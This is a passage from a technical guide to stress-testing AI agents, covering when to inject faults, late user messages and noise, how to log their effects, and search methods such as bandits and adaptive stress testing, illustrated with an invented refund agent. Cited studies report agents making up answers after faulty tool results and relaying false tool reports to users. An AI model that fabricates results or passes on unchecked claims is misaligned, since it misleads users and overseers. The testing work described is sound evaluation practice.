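1. Measure the normal run. Run each task several times with nothing injected, and record how many steps it takes and which tool the agent calls at each one. Gulati and colleagues averaged three runs with complete instructions, separately for each model and task.
2. Set the injection points. For a normal length of B actions and a fraction t, they used action max(1, ⌊B × t⌋), where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. In a 20-action run, fractions of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% give actions 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18. In a six-action run, 10% and 30% both give action 1, so they are the same test.
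3. Inject the fault once, and decide beforehand what happens if the agent tries again. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave time-outs and locked databases a 50% chance of clearing on each retry, while a file without read permission stayed unreadable.
4. Check that the fault reached the agent and changed what it saw.
5. Let the run continue until the agent finishes or reaches the step limit. Record the final state of the database, what the agent told the user, and how many extra steps it took.

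A correct final state can hide a mistake made along the way. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents under disturbed conditions, also uses a stricter measure that counts a run as successful only if the outcome is correct and every step was valid. If the invented refund agent paid a customer twice and then reversed the second payment, the run would pass a check of the final balance but fail the stricter measure.

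Agents also take different steps from run to run, even on the same task, so step 9 may not always be the same tool call. If the test environment can save and restore its state, the tester can replay a recorded run up to step 9, inject the fault, and do the same for every other step. Each test then has the same history as the recorded run up to the injection. As with reasoning traces, it's worth recording several runs of each task.

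### Information that arrives late

Gulati and colleagues used 84 versions of tasks from which some information had been removed. The missing information concerned the goal (such as the file format the user wanted), the input (where to find the data), a constraint (a rule or threshold) or the context. The tasks came from three benchmarks:

- MCP-Atlas has short tasks that use software tools, with normal runs of 6 to 20 actions.
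- TheAgentCompany has office tasks in a simulated company, with 6 to 49 actions.
- SWE-Bench Pro has code repairs, with 1 to 121 actions.

GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash ran all three benchmarks, and DeepSeek V3.2 ran only MCP-Atlas. The agents could not ask questions but received the missing information in a short message from the user, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." With three runs in each condition, the experiment took 6,048 runs.

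The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of the three runs succeeded. A case is one task version run by one model.

| Benchmark and missing information | Cases | Given at the start | Never given | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 18 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 28 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
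| TheAgentCompany, goal | 65 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 21 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 31 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

On MCP-Atlas, an agent that learned the goal 10% of the way through did almost as well as one that knew it from the start, and an agent that learned it at 70% did no better than one that never learned it. According to the abstract, goal information loses nearly all its value after 10%, and input information stays useful until about halfway. But about a quarter of the benefit of goal information remained at 30%. For input information, the score at the halfway point was 0.36, compared with 0.33 without it, a difference of about one case in 28.

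The abstract also claims that any clarification after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than none at all. The results from SWE-Bench Pro contradict this. Agents that learned a constraint at 90% scored 0.68, compared with 0.56 for those that never learned it, and late information about goals and inputs helped too. Of the study's 22 scores for messages at 70% or 90%, across all benchmarks and kinds of information, twelve are above the score without the information, four are equal to it and six are below. The largest drop in a group of more than five cases was about two cases in 28, for input information at 90% on MCP-Atlas. Late information often didn't help, but the study has little evidence that it did harm.

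Gulati and colleagues explain the loss of value with a simple model. If V(t) is the value of information that arrives at point t, then

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

where C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing information. If 60% of the actions depended on it, the information can be worth at most 40% of its original value. The model assumes that the agent can't undo those actions. This suits a payment better than a draft, and it may be why late messages still helped with code, which an agent can rewrite.

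Their closest measure of C(t) is the share of actions before the message that did not appear in runs with complete instructions. On MCP-Atlas, this share rose only from 38.4% to 39.7% between the 10% and 30% points, while the score for goal information fell from 0.78 to 0.50. Wasted actions alone therefore don't seem to explain the drop, though the comparison is rough because the share combines all kinds of missing information.

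To estimate average performance in use, a tester would also need to know when such messages normally arrive. Gulati and colleagues ran 300 further sessions on TheAgentCompany in which the agents could ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Of the first questions, 72% came between 25% and 50% of the way through the session. An average that reflects this pattern would give little weight to messages at 10% or 90%. The prompt included a warning that information might be missing and an instruction to ask for it, so the agents would probably ask less often in ordinary use.

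### Shared timing or shared difficulty

Gulati and colleagues argue that the effects of timing come mostly from the task rather than the model, because different models' scores were correlated. They measured this with Kendall's τ, which is based on how often two models rank pairs of results in the same order. It is 1 if the models always agree and about 0 if their rankings are unrelated. The values were between 0.78 and 0.87 on TheAgentCompany, and between 0.34 and 0.67 across all the benchmarks.

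However, they correlated the models' scores, not the changes in those scores as the message moved. Suppose two models solve an easy task at all five injection points and fail a hard task at all five. Their scores are perfectly correlated, but timing has no effect on either model. The study's highest correlations come from TheAgentCompany, where timing made almost no visible difference. Scores for goal information stayed within 4 points of the score without it, and agents failed every task with a missing constraint. These correlations are probably high mainly because the same tasks were hard for each model.

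A better test would subtract each task's average score over the five points before comparing the models. This would remove the effect of the task's difficulty and leave only the effect of timing. The test would also need more than three runs at each point, because the remaining differences would otherwise be very noisy.

### One success in three runs

The study counts a case as solved if any of its three runs succeeds, so the refund agent could pay twice in two of the three runs and the case would still count as solved. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of solving a case is 1 − (1 − p)³. When an injection lowers p from 90% to 50%, runs fail five times as often, but the score falls only from 99.9% to 87.5%.

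This measure is useful for testing whether an agent can do a task at all, especially if someone will check several attempts and keep the best. It's a poor measure of the worst case because it discards the failures the tester is looking for. As with interrupted reasoning, the average success rate is a better measure and needs no extra data.

### Noise in the middle of a run

Wang and colleagues gave agents ambiguous or contradictory user messages and tool results that were missing, wrong or misleading. A language model wrote this noise from prompts the researchers had tuned to hurt the performance of OpenAI's o3 as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. They used the same prompts to test 24 models, whose accuracy fell by 20.8% on average.

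In a separate experiment, they added noise early, in the middle or late in the run, using models from eight families. For most of the models, noise in the middle did the most harm. They don't define where the middle begins or ends in their account of this experiment, so a tester can't use the result to choose which steps to check. Three stages are also too coarse to locate a single weak step. In a 20-step run, each stage would cover six or seven steps, and a failure at only one of them would look like a mild weakness across the whole stage.

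Wang and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Early in a run, the agent is uncertain and therefore cautious, and late in the run, few choices remain. In the middle, it makes firmer decisions based on what it has learned, so it may treat noise as reliable information. Their other results support this conjecture only partly. In runs without noise, the agents' uncertainty, measured by how widely they spread probability over possible next tokens, fell as the run went on. Agents should therefore be most confident at the end, so late noise would do the least harm only if too few choices remained for it to matter.

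The kind of tool call could also explain the result. An agent might first find the customer's account, then look up the important facts, and finally send a message. Noise in the middle would then do the most harm because it would affect the most important facts. Wang and colleagues suggest that the pattern is probably inherent in how agents work, because it was similar across models. But the models worked on the same tasks, so the tasks could have caused the similarity. A tester could separate the two explanations by logging which tool each piece of noise affected and comparing the effect of noise on the same look-up at early and late steps.

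### Faults that never reach the agent

A planned fault may never happen, especially if it depends on the agent calling a particular tool. Kaynar and colleagues attached each fault to a specific call, and in 118 of 2,100 runs the agent never made that call. One fault, meant to return incomplete or altered data, fired in 307 runs but changed nothing in 84 of them, for example because the result had only one row. In total, nearly 10% of the runs had no effective fault, and the results include all of these runs. Kaynar and colleagues report that agents made up answers in 38.3% of runs with the incomplete-data fault. The rate was probably higher when the data really was incomplete.

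Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, removed such runs instead. The study tested six models on 24 tasks with four types of fault:

| Fault | Runs in which it fired | Median step | Reached the same final state as a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-out | 99% | 2 | 59.6% |
| Wrong value that looks normal | 97% | 2 | 60.4% |
| Missing tool | 71% | 5 | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 74% | 5 | 59.2% |

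The last column needs a baseline because two clean runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Against that baseline, the missing tool lowered the score by about 23 percentage points, and the other three faults had no clear effect. Kraishan excluded the runs in which the agent never called the missing tool. If those runs had been included and had matched the baseline, the drop would have been about 17 points.

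The figure that includes every planned run measures how much damage a fault does across a set of tasks, including those in which the agent never uses the broken tool. The figure that includes only the runs in which the fault fired measures how well agents cope with it, but only after the sequences of actions that led them to it. A tester should report both figures, along with how often the fault fired at each step.

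Before collecting data, Kraishan automatically checked the program that injects the faults. The check confirmed that clean runs had no injected faults, that each fault fired exactly once and no earlier than planned, and that a wrong value kept its normal format and left the underlying records unchanged. This kind of check catches programming errors, but the tester still needs a log of every run because the agent can take a route that avoids the fault even when the program works correctly.

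Identical scores with and without noise can be a sign that something went wrong. In Wang and colleagues' airline tasks, each of the 16 models had the same score, to one decimal place, with no noise and with user messages that tested the limits of the rules. In their in-store tasks, each model's score with no noise matched its score with tool results padded with irrelevant information. Agents' scores vary by about two points between repetitions, so 16 exact matches in separate runs would be very unlikely to occur by chance. Perhaps the noise never reached the agents, or the clean scores ended up in the wrong column. A log of what each agent received would show which of these happened.

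### Fault types that strike at different steps

In Kraishan's study, a time-out or a wrong value could affect any call, so it usually occurred early. A missing tool or renamed parameter took effect only when the agent called a particular tool. Comparing a time-out with a missing tool therefore mixes the effect of the fault's type with the effect of its timing.

The later step may have made missing tools look worse than they are, but it probably doesn't explain all the damage. Renamed parameters occurred at the same median step, and agents reached the clean final state after them about as often as after time-outs. Kraishan also states that later calls behaved normally, but describes a missing tool as something no retry could undo. If the tool stayed missing, some tasks may have become impossible, and the low score would partly reflect an unfair test.

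Time-outs and wrong values are easier to compare because both occurred at a median of step 2. Agents treated a time-out as a problem in 91.6% of runs and a wrong value as a problem in 58.8%. They reported a problem in 26.8% of clean runs in which the call had succeeded.

To separate the effect of a fault's type from the effect of its timing, a tester can choose one call and inject every type of fault into it, one per run. For the refund agent, the tester could make the payment call time out in one run, reject a parameter in another, and return a wrong amount in a third. Repeating this at every step shows whether the worst step depends on the type of fault.

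The step limit can also distort the comparison. Kraishan stopped each run after 15 tool calls, so a fault at step 5 left the agent fewer calls to recover than one at step 2. Between 29% and 32% of runs with the later faults reached the limit, compared with about 25% of runs with the earlier faults and 23% of clean runs. The tester could allow the same number of steps after every fault, or set the limit high enough that clean runs rarely reach it.

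Kraishan's study injected most faults before the middle of the run. The injector targeted a step equal to half the number of user messages, but a run usually contains more tool calls than messages. As a result, 42.1% of the faults occurred at step 1 or 2, and the study provides little evidence about faults near the end.

### What the agent can still learn after the fault

Two agents can meet the same fault at the same step and then see different evidence. In one test from *SSCBench*, an airline tool reports that it has changed a reservation when it hasn't. The agent can discover this by reading the reservation again. To interpret what happens next, a tester needs to log three moments:

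- T_F is when the fault reaches the agent.
- T_E is when the agent has seen enough evidence to contradict it.
- T_S is when the agent first uses the affected information, correctly or not.

The evidence arrives in time if T_E comes before T_S. If T_E comes later, the agent may already have told the customer that the flight was changed.

In 101 of 141 runs of this test, the agent relied on the false report. In 17 of those runs, it had already seen the unchanged reservation, so it had evidence against the report. In the other 84, it trusted the tool without checking first, which calls for a different fix. It saw the reservation only after using the false information in 27 of these runs, and never saw it in 57.

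The five models differed widely. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged reservation in time in all 29 runs and relied on the false report only once. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never saw it in 30 runs and relied on the false report every time. GPT-5.6 Terra usually saw it too late.

In a matched test with four of the models, removing an interface cue to reread the reservation reduced the number of runs with timely evidence from 54 out of 115 to none. The number of runs in which the agent relied on the false report rose from 76 to all 115. A tester who changed the step of the fault and unintentionally changed such a cue could easily mistake the effect of the cue for an effect of timing.

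Suppose the invented refund agent's payment goes through but the reply times out. The agent can look up the payment before trying again, or it can pay a second time and discover the first payment afterwards. Recording T_E and T_S would distinguish these cases even if the time-out occurred at the same step in both. The tester should leave the order to the agent, because deciding whether to check is part of its job, but should confirm that a check was possible before the agent had to act. *SSCBench* does this by including a fault only if it can demonstrate a legitimate sequence of actions that reveals the truth in time.

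The final answer is not enough to judge recovery. A refund agent may apologise for a double payment, for example, but the shop has still lost the money. In 26 of the 27 runs with late evidence, the agent no longer believed the false report at the end, but it had already acted on the report or passed it on. In 14 of the 17 runs with timely evidence, the agent still endorsed the report at the end. The tester should therefore record the first harmful action as well as the final state.

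### Events that arrive by the clock

All these sweeps place events by step or by a particular tool call. Nothing happens between the agent's actions unless the test causes it. In real use, a customer may send a message while the agent is waiting for a tool, or a price may change while the agent is reasoning. Wang and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to asynchronous tools, which run in parallel with the agent.

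Suppose a customer cancels a refund request 60 seconds after making it, and the agent normally pays the refund at step 9. An agent that takes 5 seconds per step has already paid by then, while one that takes 10 seconds has completed only six steps and can still stop. If the message always arrived after step 6, both agents would have time to cancel the payment.

A sweep by step tests whether an agent can handle a message once it arrives, without penalising it for being fast or slow, while a sweep by the clock also measures the effect of the agent's speed. In this example the faster agent does worse, although it might do better if the task had a deadline. A developer choosing between two agents for a live service would need to sweep by the clock, but one trying to fix a fault would usually learn more from a sweep by step.

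To run a clock sweep, the tester first measures how long clean runs take, then schedules the event at different times across that range. Some events should arrive during a tool call. Gulati and colleagues waited for a break between turns before inserting each message, so their experiment could not reveal problems with messages that arrive during a call. The tester should show the agent such a message when the product would, either at once or only when the call ends.

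Real clocks make tests harder to repeat, because a busy server can slow the agent down and move the event to a different step. A simulated clock avoids this by assigning a fixed duration to each tool call and each token the model writes. The tester can then repeat the worst cases on the real system to see whether they still occur. With either clock, the log should record the time, the step and any call in progress when the event arrived, so the tester can tell whether the agent failed because it was slow or because it handled the event badly.

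## Searching when there are too many placements to test

The full sweep of the invented refund agent takes 44,000 runs, and a sweep over orderings or clock times can take far more. A tester who can't do that many runs has to choose which placements to test, and each way of choosing can miss a different kind of weak point.

### What grids and random samples miss

An evenly spaced grid is sure to hit a weak interval only if its spacing is no wider than the interval. For example, if a tester injects time-outs at steps 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 of a 20-step run, at least one will fall within any weakness that lasts four steps, but they will all miss a three-step weakness at steps 7 to 9.

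Random sampling works equally well whether or not the weak placements are next to each other. If 2% of placements fail every time, the tester needs 149 independent draws for a 95% chance of hitting at least one, by the same formula as for random orders. If that 2% forms a single unbroken interval, an even grid of 50 points will always hit it. But a grid can do much worse when weak placements recur at regular intervals. If the agent writes to a database at every fourth step and only those steps are weak, a grid with the same spacing hits either all of them or none.

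Independent draws can also repeat a placement, which wastes runs on a small grid. For the refund agent, 2% of the 220 placements is about four, and a tester who never repeats a placement needs to test 116 for a 95% chance of including at least one of those four. If only one placement is bad, the tester needs 209, so sampling saves only 11 runs compared with testing every placement.

All these figures assume that the system fails every time at a bad placement, so one run is enough to find it. If a bad placement only lowers the success rate from 80% to 60%, a single failure is weak evidence, and the tester needs dozens of runs at each placement.

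### From a coarse grid to a fine one

A coarse-to-fine search tests a sparse grid and then looks more closely around the lowest scores. For the invented refund agent, it could work like this:

1. Choose five depths for the policy sentence (10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%) and five steps for the time-out (2, 6, 10, 14 and 18). This gives 5 × 5 = 25 placements.
2. Run each of the 40 tasks once at every placement, for 1,000 runs.
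3. Pick the three placements with the lowest average scores.
4. Test the eight neighbours of each, which are up to ten percentage points of depth and one step away. This adds 24 placements and 960 runs, or slightly fewer if two of the three share neighbours.
5. Take the lowest-scoring placement to a confirmation run.

The search takes 1,960 runs instead of 44,000. Much of that saving comes from running each task once instead of five times, which alone would reduce the full grid to 8,800 runs. The search itself reduces the number of runs by a further factor of about 4.5.

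Following up three placements instead of one gives some protection against noise, because the worst placement on the coarse grid may have scored lowest by chance. Even if the agent's true success rate were 80% everywhere, the lowest of 25 scores based on 40 runs each would be about 68%.

The search also assumes that bad placements have bad neighbours. This is reasonable for depth, where nearby positions often give similar scores, but tool calls can differ completely from one step to the next. Suppose step 8 is the payment call and steps 7 and 9 are harmless look-ups. The coarse grid tests steps 6 and 10, whose neighbours are steps 5, 7, 9 and 11, so the search can never reach step 8. It can never reach steps 4, 12, 16 or 20 either, so it misses a quarter of the 220 placements.

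For this agent, the tester would do better to test all 20 steps on a coarse grid of three depths, which makes 60 placements, or 2,400 runs. The tester would then miss an isolated bad step only if the input did no harm there at any of the three depths.

### Spending runs where scores look low

A fixed plan wastes many runs on placements that clearly work. Bandit methods avoid this by using the results so far to decide where the next run should go. The name comes from the problem of a gambler who has to learn which slot machine, or one-armed bandit, pays best. Here the tester wants the placement that pays worst. One common algorithm has four steps:

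1. Run a few tasks at every placement.
2. For each placement p, calculate L(p) = m(p) − c × √(ln N / n(p)). Here m(p) is the success rate so far, n(p) is the number of runs at that placement, N is the total number of runs, and c is a constant that sets how strongly the search favours placements with few runs.
3. Run the next task at the placement with the lowest L(p).
4. Update the figures and repeat until the budget runs out.

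Suppose a search has used 100 runs and c is 0.5. Placement A has succeeded in 18 of 30 runs, and placement B in 4 of 5. A's value is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40, and B's is 0.80 − 0.48 = 0.32. If all the other placements have higher values, the next run goes to B, because five runs are too few to rule it out as the worst placement. If B succeeds twice more, its value rises to 0.45, which is above A's, and the search returns to A. The tester should use the tasks in the same order at every placement to keep the comparison fair.

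A simpler version works in rounds and drops the placements where the agent did best after each one. For the refund agent, the tester could run five tasks at all 220 placements, ten more at the worst 55, and 20 more at the worst 14. That takes 1,100 + 550 + 280 = 1,930 runs, about as many as the coarse-to-fine search, and it tests every placement on at least five tasks. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time at most placements, a placement where it always fails is practically certain to survive the first round. A placement where it succeeds 40% of the time has about a 90% chance of surviving, and one where it succeeds 60% of the time has about a two-in-three chance.

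| Search of the invented refund agent | Runs | Finding one isolated bad step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 grid, then neighbours | 1,960 | Impossible for five of the 20 steps, and partly luck for the ten others off the grid |
| Every step at three depths | 2,400 | Likely if the step is also bad at one of those depths |
| Rounds of elimination over all 220 placements | 1,930 | Likely if the drop is large |

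Bayesian optimisation also uses earlier results to choose each test, but it fits a statistical model to them to predict scores at untested placements. The model gives each placement a predicted score μ(p) and an uncertainty σ(p), which is small near placements already tested. The search next tests the placement where μ(p) − κ × σ(p) is lowest, and κ plays the same role as c. If scores are low at 40% and 60% depth, the model will predict a low score at 50%, and the search will probably test that depth soon.

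A model that predicts the score at each untested step from the scores at nearby steps can find a smooth dip in very few tests, but it may wrongly predict that an isolated bad step is safe because the scores around it were good. The tester can reduce this risk by giving the predictive model the name of the tool called at each step, so that it can treat two payment calls as similar even when they are many steps apart. With access to the language model's weights, the tester could instead train a network like Chen and colleagues' P-Net.

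Adaptive searches deliberately test bad placements more often, so the plain average of all their runs will be too low. A tester who also needs the average over placements should calculate it from the first round, in which every placement gets the same number of runs.

### Searching through sequences of disturbances

A real run may contain several disturbances, such as a late message followed by a time-out. If each of 20 steps can have a time-out, a new message or neither, there are 3²⁰ possible sequences, or about 3.5 billion. Adaptive stress testing searches them by building sequences one step at a time and learning which choices lead towards failure.

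Lee and colleagues define the goal as finding the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure:

maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_T | s_T), subject to the run ending in a failure

Here xₜ is the disturbance at step t, sₜ is the simulation's state at that step, and p is the probability of that disturbance in real operation. The probability matters because nearly any system will fail under extreme enough conditions. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into the lane at the last moment, and engineers would learn little from a search that kept returning that crash.

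To turn this goal into something a learning algorithm can pursue, Lee and colleagues give it a reward at each step:

- While the run continues, the reward is log p(xₜ | sₜ), which is lower for less likely disturbances.
- If the run ends in failure, the reward is a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends without failure, the reward is −d, where d measures how far the system was from failing.

Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among the sequences that end in failure, the most likely one gets the highest reward. The distance d guides the algorithm before it has found any failures. For aircraft, d is the distance between them at their closest point. There is no such obvious measure for a refund agent, but a tester could give a smaller penalty to runs in which the agent attempted a second payment and the payment system blocked it.

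Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, in which each branch of a tree is one possible disturbance. The algorithm starts at the root and follows branches with high rewards or few visits, using the bandit rule above with the sign reversed because the search looks for the highest value. When it reaches a new branch, it finishes the run with random disturbances and uses the total reward to update every branch it followed. The disturbances came from random seeds, the numbers that start a simulator's random number generator. Replaying the seeds reproduced the failure exactly, without access to the aircraft software's inner workings.

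A language-model agent may behave differently on each run of the same sequence, so a tester would need to repeat promising sequences several times and average the rewards.

In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) replaced the tree with a neural network with a memory of its earlier choices. In their example, the network controlled the disturbances as a car approached a pedestrian crossing. A single network could handle a range of starting positions and speeds, whereas their earlier solver needed a separate search for each starting condition. This would be useful for testing an agent on many similar tasks.

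Neither solver is guaranteed to find the most likely failure within a limited budget. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, warn that the method can settle on a failure that is only locally optimal, and that it needs accurate models of everyone and everything in the simulated scene.

### The aircraft results

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They found failures in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, using 2,000 simulated flights for each encounter, and in 25 of 100 encounters among three aircraft, using 1,000 for each. They also compared tree search with random sampling on two-aircraft encounters, giving both methods the same computing time.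 Random sampling found no failures at any of the time budgets they tried.

The 18% is closer to a per-item worst case than to an accident rate. The encounters started from positions that were likely to lead to a near collision, and the search then tried to cause one by choosing the pilots' movements separately for each encounter. The 18% is also a minimum, because the search may have missed failures in some of the other 82 encounters.

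Several failures depended on timing. The simulated pilots took five seconds to respond to a first instruction. In one encounter, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during those five seconds, so the pilot told to climb began climbing from below the other aircraft. The system later reversed its instruction, but another response delay left too little time. The first instruction was right when the system issued it but had become dangerous by the time the pilot followed it. A refund agent could fail in the same way if it acts on an order record after the customer has changed the order.

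Lee and colleagues also ran two systems side by side and searched for sequences that made one fail and not the other. Out of 2,700 starting situations, they found 10 in which only ACAS X failed and 22 in which only TCAS, the older system, failed. A developer could use the same method to look for placements that a new model handles worse than its predecessor, even if the new model does better on average.

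### The likeliest failure and the worst one

The failure that adaptive stress testing looks for may be neither the most harmful nor the one at the placement with the lowest score. The invented refund agent shows the difference:

| Tool call that times out | How often it happens | Failure rate when it happens | Failures per million runs | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery check | 1 run in 200 | 20% | 1,000 | Refund arrives late |
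| Payment | 1 run in 5,000 | 50% | 100 | Customer gets paid twice |
| Message to the customer | 1 run in 50,000 | 90% | 18 | Customer gets no message |

A time-out in the delivery check causes the most likely failure, one in the payment call causes the most harmful failure, a double payment, and one in the message to the customer gives the lowest score. A search for the worst fixed placement does not account for how often each time-out happens, so it would return the message. Adaptive stress testing would favour the delivery check and would not move on to the double payment, because Lee and colleagues' reward is the same for all failures, however harmful they are. A tester who cares most about double payments should count only those as failures.

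In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) changed the reward to try to find more dangerous failures. People labelled moments from simulated motorway driving as dangerous or safe, and the researchers trained a network to predict those labels. The reward was then higher when the search kept the car in danger before a crash. In one of two scenarios, the median share of unsafe moments in the failures found was 32%, compared with 21% for a reward based on the distance to the car in front. This suggests that human judgement can steer a search towards worse failures. But neither reward used probability, so the experiment doesn't show how much more dangerous these failures were than the most likely ones.

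*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three aims: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the overall probability of failure. A single search rarely achieves all three. The most likely failure in the refund table has a known probability, but the agent's overall probability of failure also depends on every other way it can fail.

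### Predicting dangerous moments in self-driving cars

Testers can save even more runs if a model of the system that takes little compute to run can predict which faults will matter. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues did this for driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). They looked for single faults that could cause an accident, such as a wrong throttle value in one camera frame. They considered 98,400 possible faults, made up of 41 types at each of 2,400 moments in a driving scenario. Simulating all of them would have taken 615 days.

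Their method first records a run without faults. For every moment and every type of fault, a Bayesian network (a model of how each variable affects the others) then predicts how the car would move next. From this it calculates the safety margin

δ = d_safe − d_stop

where d_safe is how far the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is how far it needs to stop. The program selects a fault if δ is positive without it and zero or negative with it. Only the selected faults go into the full simulator.

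In three scenarios with Baidu's software, the program selected 561 faults in less than four hours. When Jha and colleagues simulated them, 460 (82%) caused an accident or made the car leave its lane. About 5,000 random injections over several weeks had caused neither.

All 460 hazards came from 68 of the 7,200 moments, and these fell at recognisable points in the drive. Many were when the software first detected a pedestrian or when the car began to brake, and others were during turns with no vehicle ahead to follow. In one motorway example, another car's lane change had cut the safety margin from 20 metres to 2, and a burst of throttle at that moment caused a crash.

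The comparison with random injection is not quite fair, though. The three scenarios had 295,200 possible faults, so the 460 hazards were about one in 640. A random sample of 5,000 from the same list should have hit about eight. But Jha and colleagues' random tests included other kinds of fault, and 2,400 of them flipped bits in the graphics processors running NVIDIA's software. Those faults were much less likely to affect the car's driving.

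Jha and colleagues also claim that their method was 3,690 times faster than testing every fault. That figure compares 615 days with four hours, but leaves out the roughly 54 hours they spent simulating the selected faults. The 615 days also cover only one scenario, while the four hours cover three. Correcting for both gives a speed-up of about 760, before counting the runs needed to train the network. The method is still very efficient, but nobody knows how many dangerous faults it missed, because the team simulated only the faults it selected.

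No equation of motion predicts what a language model will do, so an agent tester can't copy this method directly. But the tester can search the logs of clean runs for moments with a small margin for error. For the refund agent, these are the steps just before a payment or a message to the customer, when the agent has little chance left to notice a mistake. Starting there is a sensible use of limited runs, as long as some runs test other steps in case the guess is wrong.

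### Covering every short sequence

Software testers often assume that a failure depends on only a few factors or events, even when a system has many. They can then choose a small set of tests, called a covering array, that includes every small combination. *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (2017) gives an example with four settings, each with three possible values. There are 81 combinations, but ten tests are enough to include every pair of values from different settings.

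A covering array can't reduce the refund agent's 220 placements, because the grid has only two factors, depth and step, and each pair of values is a separate placement. It becomes useful when the tester adds a third factor, such as three kinds of filler. Testing every combination would triple the number of runs. The tester can instead rotate the fillers across the grid so that each filler appears with every depth and every step, which keeps the total at 44,000 runs. Each pair of depth and step then appears with only one filler, so the test can miss a failure that needs a particular combination of all three.

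To test the order of events, testers use sequence covering arrays. *Generalized Coverage Criteria for Combinatorial Sequence Testing* (2022) credits the idea to Kuhn and Higdon. *Towards Unified Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2016) defines them as arrays that include every valid sequence of t events at least once, possibly with other events in between. When t is 2 and any order is valid, two tests are enough, because running the events in any order and then in reverse covers both orders of every pair.

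Six events have 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 ordered sequences of three. A random order of all six contains any given sequence, possibly with other events in between, with probability 1/6, so m random orders miss an average of 120 × (5/6)ᵐ sequences. With 27 orders, that average is below one, so at least one set of 27 must include every sequence. Testing every possible order would take 720, and a carefully built set may need fewer than 27.

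A covering array's guarantee is weaker for language models than for ordinary software, because a model that fails on a bad sequence only 30% of the time will probably pass a single test of it. The array also allows other events between any two events, so it may never test those two next to each other. It can therefore miss a problem that occurs only when one solved example comes directly after another.

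### Random timing with a guaranteed chance of success

Programs that do several things at once have a similar problem with timing. Each thread (a sequence of instructions that runs alongside others) may pause at any point, and some bugs appear only when the pauses fall in a particular pattern. *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (Burckhardt et al., 2010) describes a method that chooses the timing at random and has a known minimum chance of finding such a bug.

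The scheduler gives each thread a random priority and always runs the highest-priority thread that is ready. At a few randomly chosen steps, it moves the running thread to a low priority. For a program with n threads and k steps, one run finds a bug of depth d with probability of at least

1 / (n × kᵈ⁻¹)

The depth is the smallest number of ordering constraints that will expose the bug. If the bug appears whenever event a comes before event b, the depth is 1. Some later work, such as *Hitting Families of Schedules for Asynchronous Programs* (2016), counts the events instead of the constraints and gives this bug a depth of 2. Putting that 2 into the formula above would make the bug seem much harder to find.

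Suppose an agent and a customer's messages act as two threads over a total of 20 steps. For a bug of depth 2, the minimum chance of finding it in each run is 1 / (2 × 20) = 2.5%, so 119 runs give at least a 95% chance of finding it. For a bug of depth 3, the minimum chance per run is 1 in 800, so the tester needs 2,396 runs to guarantee the same 95% chance. These numbers hold however rare the bug would be under ordinary timing.

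The guarantee assumes that the right timing always triggers the bug. If the agent makes the mistake only 40% of the time under that timing, the chance of finding a bug of depth 2 falls from 2.5% to 1% per run, and the tester needs 299 runs instead of 119. The method also requires control over when each event happens, so it suits a simulated clock better than a live service.

Later work supports random timing, at least for conventional software. *Concurrency Testing in the Linux Kernel via eBPF* (2025) reports that random schedulers tend to outperform systematic ones at scale and that Amazon and Microsoft have used them. According to *Fray* (2025), a comparison of several methods found this scheduler the most effective, followed by a simple random walk. At least one newer scheduler has since outperformed the top-ranked one. *Randomized Testing of Distributed Systems with Probabilistic Guarantees*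 (Kulahcioglu Ozkan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2018) applies the same approach to systems spread over several computers, which are closer to a team of agents sending one another messages.

The random walk came second, so a tester who builds a complicated search for an agent should also run a plain random sample with the same budget. The extra work is worthwhile only if the search finds worse placements than the random sample does.

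### Reusing a bad case on another model

A search would need far fewer tests if the worst placement for one model were also the worst for others, but evidence from prompt wording suggests it may not be. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* compared seven models on eleven phrasings of each query. The same phrasing was almost never the worst for all seven. The three Llama models had the same worst phrasing for 2% of queries, and the two Gemma models did for 13%.

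These figures are close to chance. If each model's worst phrasing were picked at random from eleven, three models would share the same one for 1 query in 121 (0.8%), and two models would for 1 in 11 (9%). The models' full rankings of the phrasings agreed only slightly more than unrelated rankings would, scoring 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1 where seven unrelated rankings average 0.14.

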